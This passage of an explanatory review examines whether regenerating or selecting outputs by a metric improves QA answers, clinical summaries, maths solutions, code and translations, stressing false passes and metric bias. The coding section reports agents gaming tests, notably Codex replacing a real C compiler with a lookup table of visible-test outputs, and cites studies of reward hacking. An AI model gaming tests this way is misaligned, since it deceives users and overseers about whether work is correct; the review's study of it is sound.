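Ramji and colleagues also ran the loop with the ROUGE metrics alone and with WeCheck alone, which makes twelve combinations of model, dataset and metrics. BERT K-Precision, which uses a neural network to compare the answer with the document, rose in all twelve. ROUGE-L against the human answer fell in nine, including all six on QuAC, and rose by less than 0.2 points in the other three. The loop did not select on BERT K-Precision, but it did select on other measures of closeness to the document, so the rise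 in BERT K-Precision is weak evidence of better answers.

### Do longer answers explain the losses?

Ramji and colleagues attribute the lower ROUGE-L scores to longer answers. ROUGE-L penalises words that the human answer lacks, so a correct answer with more detail can score lower than a terse one. They also describe the increase in length as marginal and doubt that it could explain all the gains.

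The increase in length looks small because the averages include the answers that the loop didn't change. With FLAN-T5 on QuAC and all four metrics, only 224 of the 1,000 answers changed. The average increase of 3.7 words across all answers is therefore about 16.5 words per changed answer, and the average fall of 2.35 points in ROUGE-L is about 10.5 points. The changed answers also covered about two percentage points more of the human answer, or roughly a quarter of a word. Most of the added text was material from the document that the human writer had left out. Some users might welcome it, but the study doesn't show whether they would.

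On QuAC with WeCheck alone, FLAN-T5's recall fell from 40.21 to 38.61. Longer answers can't explain the drop, because adding words to an answer cannot lower recall. Only 65 answers changed, so each lost about 25 points on average. Llama 2's recall also fell, although its answers became slightly shorter. The loop must have replaced words that the human answers contained. Ramji and colleagues suggest this happened because WeCheck often scores a correct short answer as less supported by the document than an incorrect longer one.

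Even so, ROUGE-L against a single human answer is a poor measure of quality. When the team fine-tuned Llama 2 on human-written answers, its ROUGE-L on MultiDoc2Dial rose from 21.11 to 55.32, probably in large part because it learned to write in the same brief style. A loss of two points could also be due to style.

The comparison also covers only part of the loop, because the "before" answers had already been chosen by best-of-n selection on the same metrics. The table therefore shows what the threshold and the revisions added, not the whole procedure's gain over one ordinary answer. It also doesn't show whether revising works better than using the same computation to generate more first drafts.

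The effect of the metrics is also hard to separate from that of the revision instructions. To teach the model to be more specific, Ramji and colleagues gave it three pairs of worse and better answers. In each pair, the better answer is at least twice as long as the worse one. A model that follows these examples will write longer answers whatever metric the loop uses. With WeCheck alone, which doesn't count overlapping words, the 65 changed FLAN-T5 answers on QuAC still grew by about 13.5 words each.

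Ramji and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare FLAN-T5's answers before and after revision, using only those that had changed. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers with every set of metrics on MultiDoc2Dial, and with every set except WeCheck alone on QuAC. These preferences are evidence for the loop, but LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers. The researchers told GPT-4 to ignore length but report no test of whether it did. They acknowledge that human evaluation would have strengthened their case.

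Changing the threshold made little difference. On a development set of 2,038 MultiDoc2Dial questions, the team raised the WeCheck threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 with WeCheck as the only metric. The gain in similarity to the document grew from 0.5 to 1.3 points, while ROUGE-L against the human answer changed by at most 0.14 points at any setting. ROUGE-L for the first drafts, which the threshold can't affect, varied by about 0.5 points between runs, so any effect of the threshold on ROUGE-L is too small to distinguish from that variation.

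### Trials in which people checked the claims

More recent studies use metrics that look for unsupported claims, and some had experts count the errors that remained. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turn hospital notes into summaries for patients. A detector marked statements the notes didn't support, the model revised them, and this repeated until the detector found nothing or the attempts ran out. Clinicians who did not know which method had produced each summary then counted the hallucinations.

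The clinicians found 29 with plain prompting, 25 after revision guided by MedCAT, a tool that matches medical terms, and 22 after revision guided by a language model prompted to find errors. Revision alone was not enough, because they found 31 when the model revised its summaries without a detector. Unsupported statements about medication also rose from one to six without a detector, but there was only one with the prompted detector. The revision instructions may have contributed to the rise, because they asked for any important facts that the draft had left out.

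The counts are so small that, if errors occur independently, the standard error of the difference between 29 and 22 is about seven, as large as the difference itself. The headline result also comes from the better of the two detectors. But the clinicians' quality ratings show no sign that the loop removed errors by cutting useful content. Their mean rating for relevance was 3.23 with plain prompting and 3.95 with the prompted detector. Revising without a detector scored higher still, at 4.20, so the improvement came from revising rather than from the metric. The detector did improve consistency with the notes, which was rated 4.13 with it and 3.85 without it.

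Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined the metric's mistakes in more detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. If it judged a claim false, the system rewrote that claim and checked again. The researchers tested four ways of retrieving passages, with three runs of each. They then reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected on its first pass, and a physician confirmed the suspected hallucinations.

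Only 284 of the 606 were true hallucinations; 235 were the checker's own errors, and 87 were claims that differed from the guideline because they followed another source or version. A team that trusted the checker would have reported about twice as many hallucinations as the checker had correctly detected.

Between 85% and 95% of the loops ended with the checker accepting the answer, depending on the retrieval method. In the remaining cases, 76 rejected claims stayed in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were errors, 17 of which the corrections had introduced. This count appears to omit errors that the checker accepted.

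Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold and left genuine errors in 1.7% of final answers. Other results in the study suggest that more errors got through. A single run of the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. When the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts, the estimated share of missed errors was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The loop probably improved the answers, but the checker's final verdicts were too favourable to measure by how much.

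False alarms matter more when the loop deletes whatever it flags. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) took 916 answers that a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content, split each answer into claims, and acted on every claim with a support score below 0.50. One version of the repair deleted the claim, another tried to replace it with text from the source, and a third had a model rewrite it. The second and third versions scored each replacement before accepting it.

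Measured against the dataset's human annotations, the metric flagged 86% of the unsupported claims at the 0.50 threshold, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean.

In scores from each of three LLM judges, every kind of repair reduced hallucination, and deletion reduced it most. But deletion kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. A system can always lower its hallucination score by deleting more, even if the remaining answer isn't useful. Keeping more text doesn't guarantee quality either. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a source sentence about the menu, and the replacement counted as retained content.

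The size of the improvement depended heavily on which model judged the answers. Rewriting cut the share of answers with hallucinations by 28 percentage points according to Qwen-2.5-32B, 21 according to Llama-3.1-70B and 1.5 according to Gemma-2-27B. Qwen-2.5-32B also scored the claims for the repair system, so its larger figure may partly reflect metric bias, the tendency of a metric to overrate outputs it helped to select. Gemma flagged hallucinations in nearly every answer, both before and after repair, which largely explains its small figure. Mulakkayala and colleagues collected no human ratings of the repaired answers, so they do not recommend any of the three repairs over the others.

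Selecting among complete summaries avoids clumsy edits, but the choice can still be poor. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) reranked 16 summaries of each news article. When they sampled the candidates randomly and chose by FENICE, which measures consistency with the source, the average score on another factuality metric, FIZZ, rose from 39.4 to 55.8. Word overlap with human summaries also rose slightly. When the candidates came from a search for likely but varied summaries, the same selection raised the average FIZZ score only from 68.4 to 68.9 and lowered the overlap with human summaries. The search had already produced summaries with high factuality scores, which left less room for reranking to improve them.

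Soetedjo and colleagues got better results when they combined consistency with agreement among summaries from the same model, which penalised candidates for unusual claims. Human evaluators preferred these summaries to those of other systems. The comparison supports using both measures to select summaries, but it doesn't test a loop that stops at a threshold.

### A score trained on correct answers

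Mathematics problems have definite answers, so researchers can count how many a loop gets right. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) used such problems to test regeneration in diffusion language models in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*. A diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing one token after another. The models in this study generated each response one 32-token block at a time.

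Oh and colleagues first tried correcting individual mistakes in small Sudoku puzzles. In 77 failed puzzles, they masked exactly the incorrect cells and had the model fill them in again. This fixed only six puzzles, because the surrounding text still supported the original mistake. They therefore chose to regenerate whole blocks.

To train the metric, they had a model answer 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four times each. They labelled every partial response by whether the final answer was correct, so a sound first block can get a bad label if the model goes wrong later. They trained a small addition to the model, about 1% of its size, to predict these labels and to rank successful attempts at a question above failed ones, which is the comparison the loop has to make.

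After each block, the metric scores the response so far. If the score is below 0.5, the loop masks the block, generates four alternatives and keeps the highest-scoring version, which may be the original. It can do this up to three times per problem. In one problem, Mulan has $40, receives $100, and buys two pairs of jeans at $30 each and a bag for $20. The model correctly worked out that she had $140 before shopping, but its next block added the prices instead of subtracting them and gave $220. That block scored 0.039. Two of the four alternatives repeated the mistake and scored 0.035. The other two subtracted correctly and scored 0.997, and the model then gave the right answer, $60.

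The table shows results on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems for a version of LLaDA-8B-Base that the researchers fine-tuned on GSM8K. Computation is relative to a single attempt in which the model always makes its most likely choice.

| Method | Correct answers | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.7% | 1.0 |
| Regeneration, model asked if its work is right | 67.9% | 3.6 |
| Regeneration, model's confidence in its tokens | 72.2% | 2.5 |
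| Majority vote among four attempts | 75.7% | about 4 |
| Regeneration, trained metric | 78.8% | 2.1 |
| Best-of-4, trained metric | 82.2% | 4.0 |

All three regeneration rows used the same procedure, so the differences in their results come from the metric. Asking the model whether its own work was right used more than three times the computation of a single attempt and gave no improvement. With the trained metric, the loop corrected 154 wrong answers and made 20 right ones wrong. Two repeats with different random seeds, one for training the metric and one for generating alternatives, gave 77.5% and 77.6%.

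Best-of-4 was more accurate than the loop but used nearly twice the computation. The study has no best-of-2 result, which would be the closest comparison at equal computation. The loop got more answers right than majority voting while using about half the computation. The pattern was similar on average across five mathematics and programming benchmarks, where the loop raised accuracy from 35.3% to 43.4% and best-of-4 reached 44.9%.

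*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports an experiment in which an oracle with access to the correct answers identified failed attempts, and new attempts drew on a stored memory of reflections. GPT-3.5 averaged 76.9% across a set of reasoning tasks, 9.65 percentage points higher than best-of-3 with the same kind of oracle. Systems in use have no such error-free metric, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

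As in ProMiSe, the choice of threshold mattered little on GSM8K. When Oh and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2%, while computation rose from 1.8 to 2.6 times that of a single attempt. One reason is that many blocks score near 0 or 1. In a sample of 436 partial solutions, 26% scored below 0.1 and 52% below 0.9, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only doubled the share that the loop would regenerate. The loop also keeps the original block unless an alternative scores higher, which limits the damage from unnecessary retries. On a harder set of mathematics problems, accuracy varied with the threshold and was highest at 0.5.

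Oh and colleagues tested whether choosing the best of five versions made the score too optimistic, an effect known as the winner's curse. They used the same 436 partial solutions, from 150 problems, and first converted the scores into probabilities of success using separate data. Without regeneration, the average prediction was 67.8% and actual success was 65.8%. With one regeneration at every point, the prediction was 72.1% and actual success was 70.2%. The predictions were about two percentage points too high in both cases, so choosing among five versions did not visibly increase the overestimate.

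The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. At the 0.5 threshold, the predicted gain from regeneration was 0.8 points larger than the actual gain, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 5.8. The test also covers only one regeneration at a time, but the full loop allows three in a row, each selected by the same metric.

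## Does regenerating code until it passes tests produce correct code?

Code regenerated until it passes its tests is usually more likely to be correct than code from a single attempt. But weak tests let wrong programs through, and after the first few attempts, improving the tests often helps more than making further attempts.

Code seems ideal for a regeneration loop because software can run a short program in seconds and compare its output with the expected one. A fluent explanation has no effect on the result. Programmers already use tests to decide whether each other's code is ready, so many projects have a metric before anyone sets up a loop.

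### Why a program can pass and still be wrong

Tests can easily miss errors on inputs they don't cover, as some tasks in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, show. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a model's solution that also drops the decimal part of each number, so 2.5 comes out as 2. The program passes because the original tests contain only whole numbers. Another incorrect program passes even though it drops duplicates when sorting number words, so "three one three" becomes "one three".

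*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has the same tasks as HumanEval but an average of 764 tests for each. Two open models scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests but higher on HumanEval+. The paper also found that HumanEval's reference solution to a date-checking task was wrong, so reference solutions need checking too.

A proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than tests, because a valid proof covers every input. But the proof shows only that the program meets its written specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list can be proved to satisfy it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark for code with proofs, looks for such gaps by pairing valid inputs with wrong outputs that a complete specification should reject. It aims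 for ten times as many of these pairs as correct ones. *VeriScale* (2026) points out that benchmarks of this kind typically supply only a limited number of correct pairs, which can't reveal that a specification is too loose. With proofs, the specification therefore needs testing instead of the program, and it is usually shorter and easier to read.

### Can a weak model catch up with a strong one?

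Two results from 2024 suggested that repeated sampling could be a cheap substitute for a better model. *Large Language Monkeys* reported that five attempts from a cheaper DeepSeek model solved more software issues than one attempt from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a lower price. Modal (2024), a cloud computing company, then announced that repeated attempts by the small Llama 3.1 8B could match and exceed GPT-4o on HumanEval. But if HumanEval's tests are used both to choose the program and to grade it, any incorrect program that passes them is counted as a success.

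Stroebl and colleagues used different tests to accept programs and to grade them, in work first posted in November 2024 and published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They accepted programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks, and then graded those programs with the extended "+" tests. Each model made at least 200 attempts per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The weakest model, Command Light, made 1,000 attempts per HumanEval task and still had no passing program for a substantial fraction of the tasks.

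Among accepted programs, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This pattern varied little across model families and came largely from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analysed.

On a given task, retrying doesn't make an accepted program any more likely to be correct. A weak model's score with unlimited attempts is therefore the accuracy of its accepted programs, averaged over tasks. If a stronger model's single attempts are correct more often than that, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

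The values they fitted for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval allow a rough calculation. They class 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Accepted programs are then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. Unlimited resampling would raise the share of tasks solved from 56% to 72%. That is still below the 83% of HumanEval+ tasks that GPT-4o-mini solved with single attempts in *Verification Trap*, a later study by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), though the two sets of tasks differ slightly.

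The argument assumes that each attempt gets no feedback from earlier failures and that the loop does not use a second check to choose among passing programs. Feedback or a second check could raise the ceiling. The argument also assumes that the extended tests measure correctness accurately. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the extended tests, because the test software was more likely to be at fault than the programs. Some remaining tasks are ambiguous. One doesn't specify what a function should do with an empty list, so a reasonable program can be marked wrong.

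Iyengar later reanalysed the same HumanEval and MBPP data and reported that the "false-positive rate", the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues' main result, which seems to point the other way, concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both can be true because strong models write so few wrong programs. For example, if Vicuna solved a task in 1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 80%, then at Iyengar's rates 40% of Vicuna's passing programs would be correct, compared with 93% of GPT-4o's.

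The rate probably rises because a strong model's mistakes are subtle, and only unusual inputs reveal them. Iyengar found the same ordering of models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues had not used. A team that upgrades its model should therefore measure its tests' errors again.

### How many attempts are worth making?

Stroebl and colleagues also tested penalties for false passes on real attempts, setting the penalty at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the benefit of a correct program. They shuffled each model's 200 attempts per HumanEval task 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible retry limit, treating computation as free.

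With a penalty of 4 for a false pass, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that the researchers plotted. If the penalty is high enough, the best cap is zero. The researchers report that the best cap was often below ten, but it varied a good deal. For the Code Llama and Command families, false passes became more common only gradually with more attempts, so the best cap was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why false passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but not for these families.

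With the values fitted for Llama 3.1 8B, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. This falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, as the easy tasks drop out. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, the loop should stop after one, and at eight times the harm it should not run at all. Real tasks don't fall neatly into two groups, so these figures are illustrative and shouldn't be used as settings.

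False passes were also harder to read. The researchers asked models to follow a naming style, comment every line, or keep lines and functions short, and collected 50 programs per task for each instruction. For every model and every measure, programs that passed only the original tests followed the instructions less often than those that also passed the extended tests. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since false passes are more common on hard tasks, where the code may also be longer. Even so, reviewers have reason to check an accepted program more carefully if it ignores its style instructions.

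### When a model writes the tests

People wrote the original HumanEval and MBPP tests. In practice, a loop often has to use tests written by a language model, and Stroebl and colleagues left open how that would change their results. Work by He and colleagues provides part of the answer. They used best-of-n with model-written tests as the metric. For each task, they drew 64 programs, picked one using those tests, and graded it with hidden tests.

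| Benchmark | Model | Single attempt correct | Selected program correct | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 65% | 73% | 94% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 78% | 82% | 94% |
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 87% | 95% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52% | 76% | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 81% | 91% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 74% | 86% | 91% |

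Selection helped every model, but it left many correct programs unused. DeepSeek-Coder wrote at least one correct program for 94% of the HumanEval+ tasks, but selecting by tests produced a correct one for only 73%. That 73% is still well below GPT-4o-mini's score with single attempts, as we would expect from Stroebl and colleagues' argument. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, the 7B Qwen model with 64 attempts clearly beat single attempts by the 14B model and roughly equalled those of the 32B model. A weaker model with many attempts can therefore match a stronger model's single attempts if the gap in ability is modest and the tests are good enough. When the larger models also had 64 attempts, they again scored higher than the 7B model.

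Model-written tests can also repeat the misunderstanding behind the code. He and colleagues added a false statement to each task description and left the hidden tests unchanged. In one case, the statement led models to assume that a list was sorted. The selected program stopped checking after the first even number and treated every later number as even. The model-written tests contained no list in mixed order, so this program beat a correct one among the same 64 programs. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on HumanEval+, the false statements cut the share of selected programs that were correct from 86% to 72%.

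When the prompts contained false statements, the 7B model's selected programs were correct on 77.0% of HumanEval+ tasks. Extra tests from the same source raised this by only 1.0 point, and extra programs lowered it by 0.4 points. A separate robustness check, whose instructions did not rely on the false statement, raised it by 4.7 points. With about 150 tasks, that is only seven more correct programs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The false statements were also deliberate, and ordinary task descriptions may mislead models less often.

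Trying generated tests on several programs before using them can expose poor ones. A test of a bug fix usually has to fail on the faulty code and pass on one reference fix. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a harder standard by running each generated set of tests against pools of correct and incorrect fixes. A test fails this standard if it rejects a correct fix written differently from the reference or accepts a superficial repair.

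### Larger programs and coding agents

HumanEval tasks need only a few lines of code, but current agents work on whole codebases. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for such work, takes issues from real software projects and checks fixes with the projects' own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined fixes by three leading tools on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for quality, and found incorrect fixes that passed the tests. The tools had no access to those tests, so these false passes did not come from fitting code to them.

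*SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes such errors to tests that never run the code affected by the fix, and to tests that run it but check only superficial behaviour. It writes new tests for the untested code, then has a model produce plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, and adds tests that reject them.

An agent that can see the tests and keep revising can produce false passes by fitting its code to those tests, as well as by accident. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that was working on Carbon, a date library, and added a branch to the program because of a configuration in a visible test. Such a branch might be useless for any other configuration.

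*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from tests of agents on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined the same features in ways that the written specification required. The agents included Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, both models since superseded. All the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The worst gaps grew with program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

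In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up instead of compiling. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

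Such deliberate tricks were rare. Agents more often wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. For someone who needs a working database, that program is as broken as one that cheats. But Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", which overstates how much of it is cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show reward hacking.

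Better models narrowed the gap in *SpecBench* but did not close it, and longer searches did not reliably reduce it. *EvilGenie* (2025), which measured how often commercial coding agents exploit tests, found no significant trend over time. It found far more exploitation on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but it had only nine ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones.

### What stronger tests change

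If false passes limit the share of tasks that repeated attempts can solve, stricter tests should raise that limit and make later attempts worthwhile. In the calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, if the tests accepted 1% of wrong programs instead of 25%, unlimited attempts would solve 97% of the tasks instead of 72%. On hard tasks, 94% of accepted programs would be correct, so further attempts would be worthwhile unless a false pass did about 15 times as much harm as a correct program did good.

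Iyengar's results on CodeContests fit this prediction. Its public tests rarely accept wrong programs, except on a minority of problems with much weaker tests. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs to measure the error rates, then estimated success on problems not used to plan how to spend the computation. The estimated share solved was 2.9% with a budget equal to 4 attempts by an 8B model, 7.1% with 16, 11.0% with 64 and 15.3% with 256. Some of the rise may come from larger budgets allowing attempts by a larger model. Still, the best cap on attempts for such problems is clearly not always below ten. Stroebl and colleagues' low figures are best read as specific to HumanEval's tests and the models they tried, but the ceiling itself applies wherever false passes occur.

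Which tests to add may depend on the model. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that for small models on CodeContests, different random selections of tests filtered out wrong programs about equally well, because those programs tended to fail many tests. Strong models make subtler mistakes, which probably require more carefully chosen tests.

Giving agents more visible tests has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues made tests of combined features visible, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The extra tests helped when an agent could build the missing connections between features but had no reason to. They did not make the task easier for an agent that was unable to build them.

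A strict check can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct code. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar examined an LLM judge that accepted fixes scoring at least 0.5. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, using the judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes. With more attempts, a stricter threshold worked better.

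## When a metric chooses the translation, do human judges agree that it is better?

Human judges often agree that the chosen translation is better, but the improvement tends to be smaller than the metric's scores suggest. Some choices are plainly wrong, including fluent text in the wrong language.

Translation provides unusually direct evidence about selection by a metric. Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so a system can produce a hundred candidates for one source text, and researchers have many metrics for ranking them. Professional annotators compare dozens of systems each year for WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and people evaluated about half of the pairs. For most of those, annotators marked each error as minor or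 major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA).

Human scores are noisy too. When several annotators scored the same passages, their scores correlated at 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for English to Chinese. One person's score for one passage is therefore weak evidence. The most useful comparisons average over hundreds of passages.

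### How a metric chooses among translations

Ordinarily, a translation system picks the likeliest next word at each step (greedy decoding), or keeps several partial translations and returns the likeliest complete one (beam search). Neither method uses a quality metric. In QE reranking and MBR decoding, the system produces n candidates, usually by random sampling, and a metric picks one:

```
QE reranking:  choose the candidate y_i with the highest
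               QE(source, y_i)

MBR decoding:  choose the candidate y_i with the highest
               1/(n−1) × Σ_(j≠i) metric(y_i, y_j)
```

QE reranking is best-of-n with a quality estimation model as the metric. MBR decoding uses a metric that normally compares a translation with a human reference, but compares each candidate with the other candidates instead and chooses the one with the highest average score. Suppose the candidates are "The fee is 15 euros", "The charge is 15 euros" and "The fee is 50 euros". If the first scores 0.9 against each of the others, and those two score 0.8 against each other, the first is chosen because its average is 0.9 and theirs is 0.85.

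MBR decoding therefore favours whatever most candidates agree on. That helps when errors are rare and differ from one candidate to the next, as in this example. If the model had written 50 in two of the three candidates, MBR decoding would have favoured the mistake. MBR decoding also takes much more computation than QE reranking. With 128 candidates, it needs 16,256 comparisons, while QE reranking needs 128 scores.

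### Trials in which people preferred the selected translations

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) cites earlier studies by Freitag and colleagues and by Tomani and colleagues, in which human raters preferred translations chosen with a metric to those from ordinary decoding. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger selection in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*. They drew up to 1,024 translations of each source text from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and kept the one that CometKiwi, a quality-estimation model from the COMET family, scored highest. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each model size.

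| Model size (parameters) | Human score, one sample | Human score, best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Selection brought the two largest models to about the level of the human reference translations, which scored 73.5. All five models improved, the weaker ones most, as we would expect if the QE model is better at rejecting bad translations than at choosing among good ones.

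The weak baseline partly explains the size of the gains. The single translations were random samples at temperature 1.0, which produces more mistakes than greedy decoding, so greedy decoding might have achieved some of the improvement in one attempt. With 50 passages per model, small differences are also unreliable. Single samples from the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly below those from the 3-billion-parameter model.

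Tan and colleagues asked people to rate only one sample and the best of 1,024, so the ratings can't show whether quality peaked somewhere in between. Scores from neural metrics kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while scores based on shared words or characters peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Small models with 1,024 candidates never overtook larger models on the word and character scores, but some did with the human raters. The best of 1,024 from the 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.8, about the same as one sample from the model five times its size.

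Selection was least trustworthy for English to Icelandic, where the models most needed help. Icelandic has much less training text, and most of the models wrote it badly, often mixing in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, the neural metric scores again rose steadily, but the word and character scores dropped sharply for every model except the largest. The study has no human ratings for Icelandic, but its printed examples are garbled, and the QE model scored the garbled text it picked from four candidates higher than a single sample.

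### Why a second metric doesn't settle the matter

To test how far the scores of selected translations can be trusted, Kovacs and colleagues at Google generated 128 candidates for each source text and selected among them with many different metrics. They then scored each set of selected translations with all the metrics. This comparison can reveal metric bias, because if a metric overrates the translations it was used to select, its scores will show an improvement that the other metrics' scores do not.

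MetricX predicts the amount of error in a translation, so lower scores are better. Selecting translations by MetricX cut the MetricX score from 1.58 under ordinary decoding to 0.656, a fall of 58%. The same selection lowered the score on chrF, a character-overlap metric, from 57.2 to 50.3, which is clearly worse by that measure.

Neither the MetricX score nor the chrF score can show whether the selected translations are better, because MetricX was used to select them and chrF penalises good paraphrases. (In a later study by Tan and colleagues, human raters favoured selected translations that scored poorly on word and character overlap.) Kovacs and colleagues therefore had people annotate the errors in translations for six language pairs.

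Neural metrics overestimated the quality of the translations they had selected, compared with the human ratings. They also overestimated translations that other neural metrics had selected. This second result matters more in practice, because the usual precaution against metric bias is to choose with one metric and report another.

The precaution works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. Neural translation metrics tend to learn from similar human ratings, and many start from similar multilingual language models, so they can share a liking for the same faults. A simple model shows how much this could matter:

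```
score from metric A = quality + shared error + A's own error
score from metric B = quality + shared error + B's own error
```

Suppose each metric's score combines real quality, an error both metrics share and an error of its own, and that these three parts are independent and vary equally. If selecting translations by metric A raises their average A score by three points, one point comes from real quality, one from the shared error and one from A's own error. Metric B wasn't used in the selection, so its own error still averages zero and its average score rises by two points. The smaller rise in B correctly shows that A overstates the improvement, but it is still twice the real gain. Only a judge that doesn't share the error, such as a careful human reader, would find a gain of one point.

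Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters scored translations chosen by an ensemble of several metrics higher than those chosen by a single metric. In the same model, averaging A and B halves the variance of their separate errors, so the same amount of selection gives about 10% more real quality. Adding an unlimited number of similar metrics would raise the improvement to only 22%, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. For the same reason, an ensemble can choose better translations and still score them too high.

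### A system that topped the automatic ranking

WMT's organisers published their 2025 automatic results before the human ones. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its ranking might be biased towards systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said that the human ranking would replace it. Eleven of the participating teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine mentioned QE.

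For most language pairs, the automatic ranking averaged scores from two LLM judges, two trained metrics that used a human reference, and one QE model. The organisers chose different kinds of metric so that each might compensate for the others' weaknesses, and included LLM judges partly to reduce the advantage of reranking. However, Kocmi and colleagues note that some participants had used the same judging method as a reward during training.

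Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a seven-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Its best human ranking was between first and third, for English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, was in the top group for 14 language pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's high metric scores were partly deserved. In WMT's category for openly available models of up to 20 billion parameters, annotators placed it in the top group for ten language pairs, more than any other system. But the scores exaggerated its quality so much that it appeared to beat far larger models.

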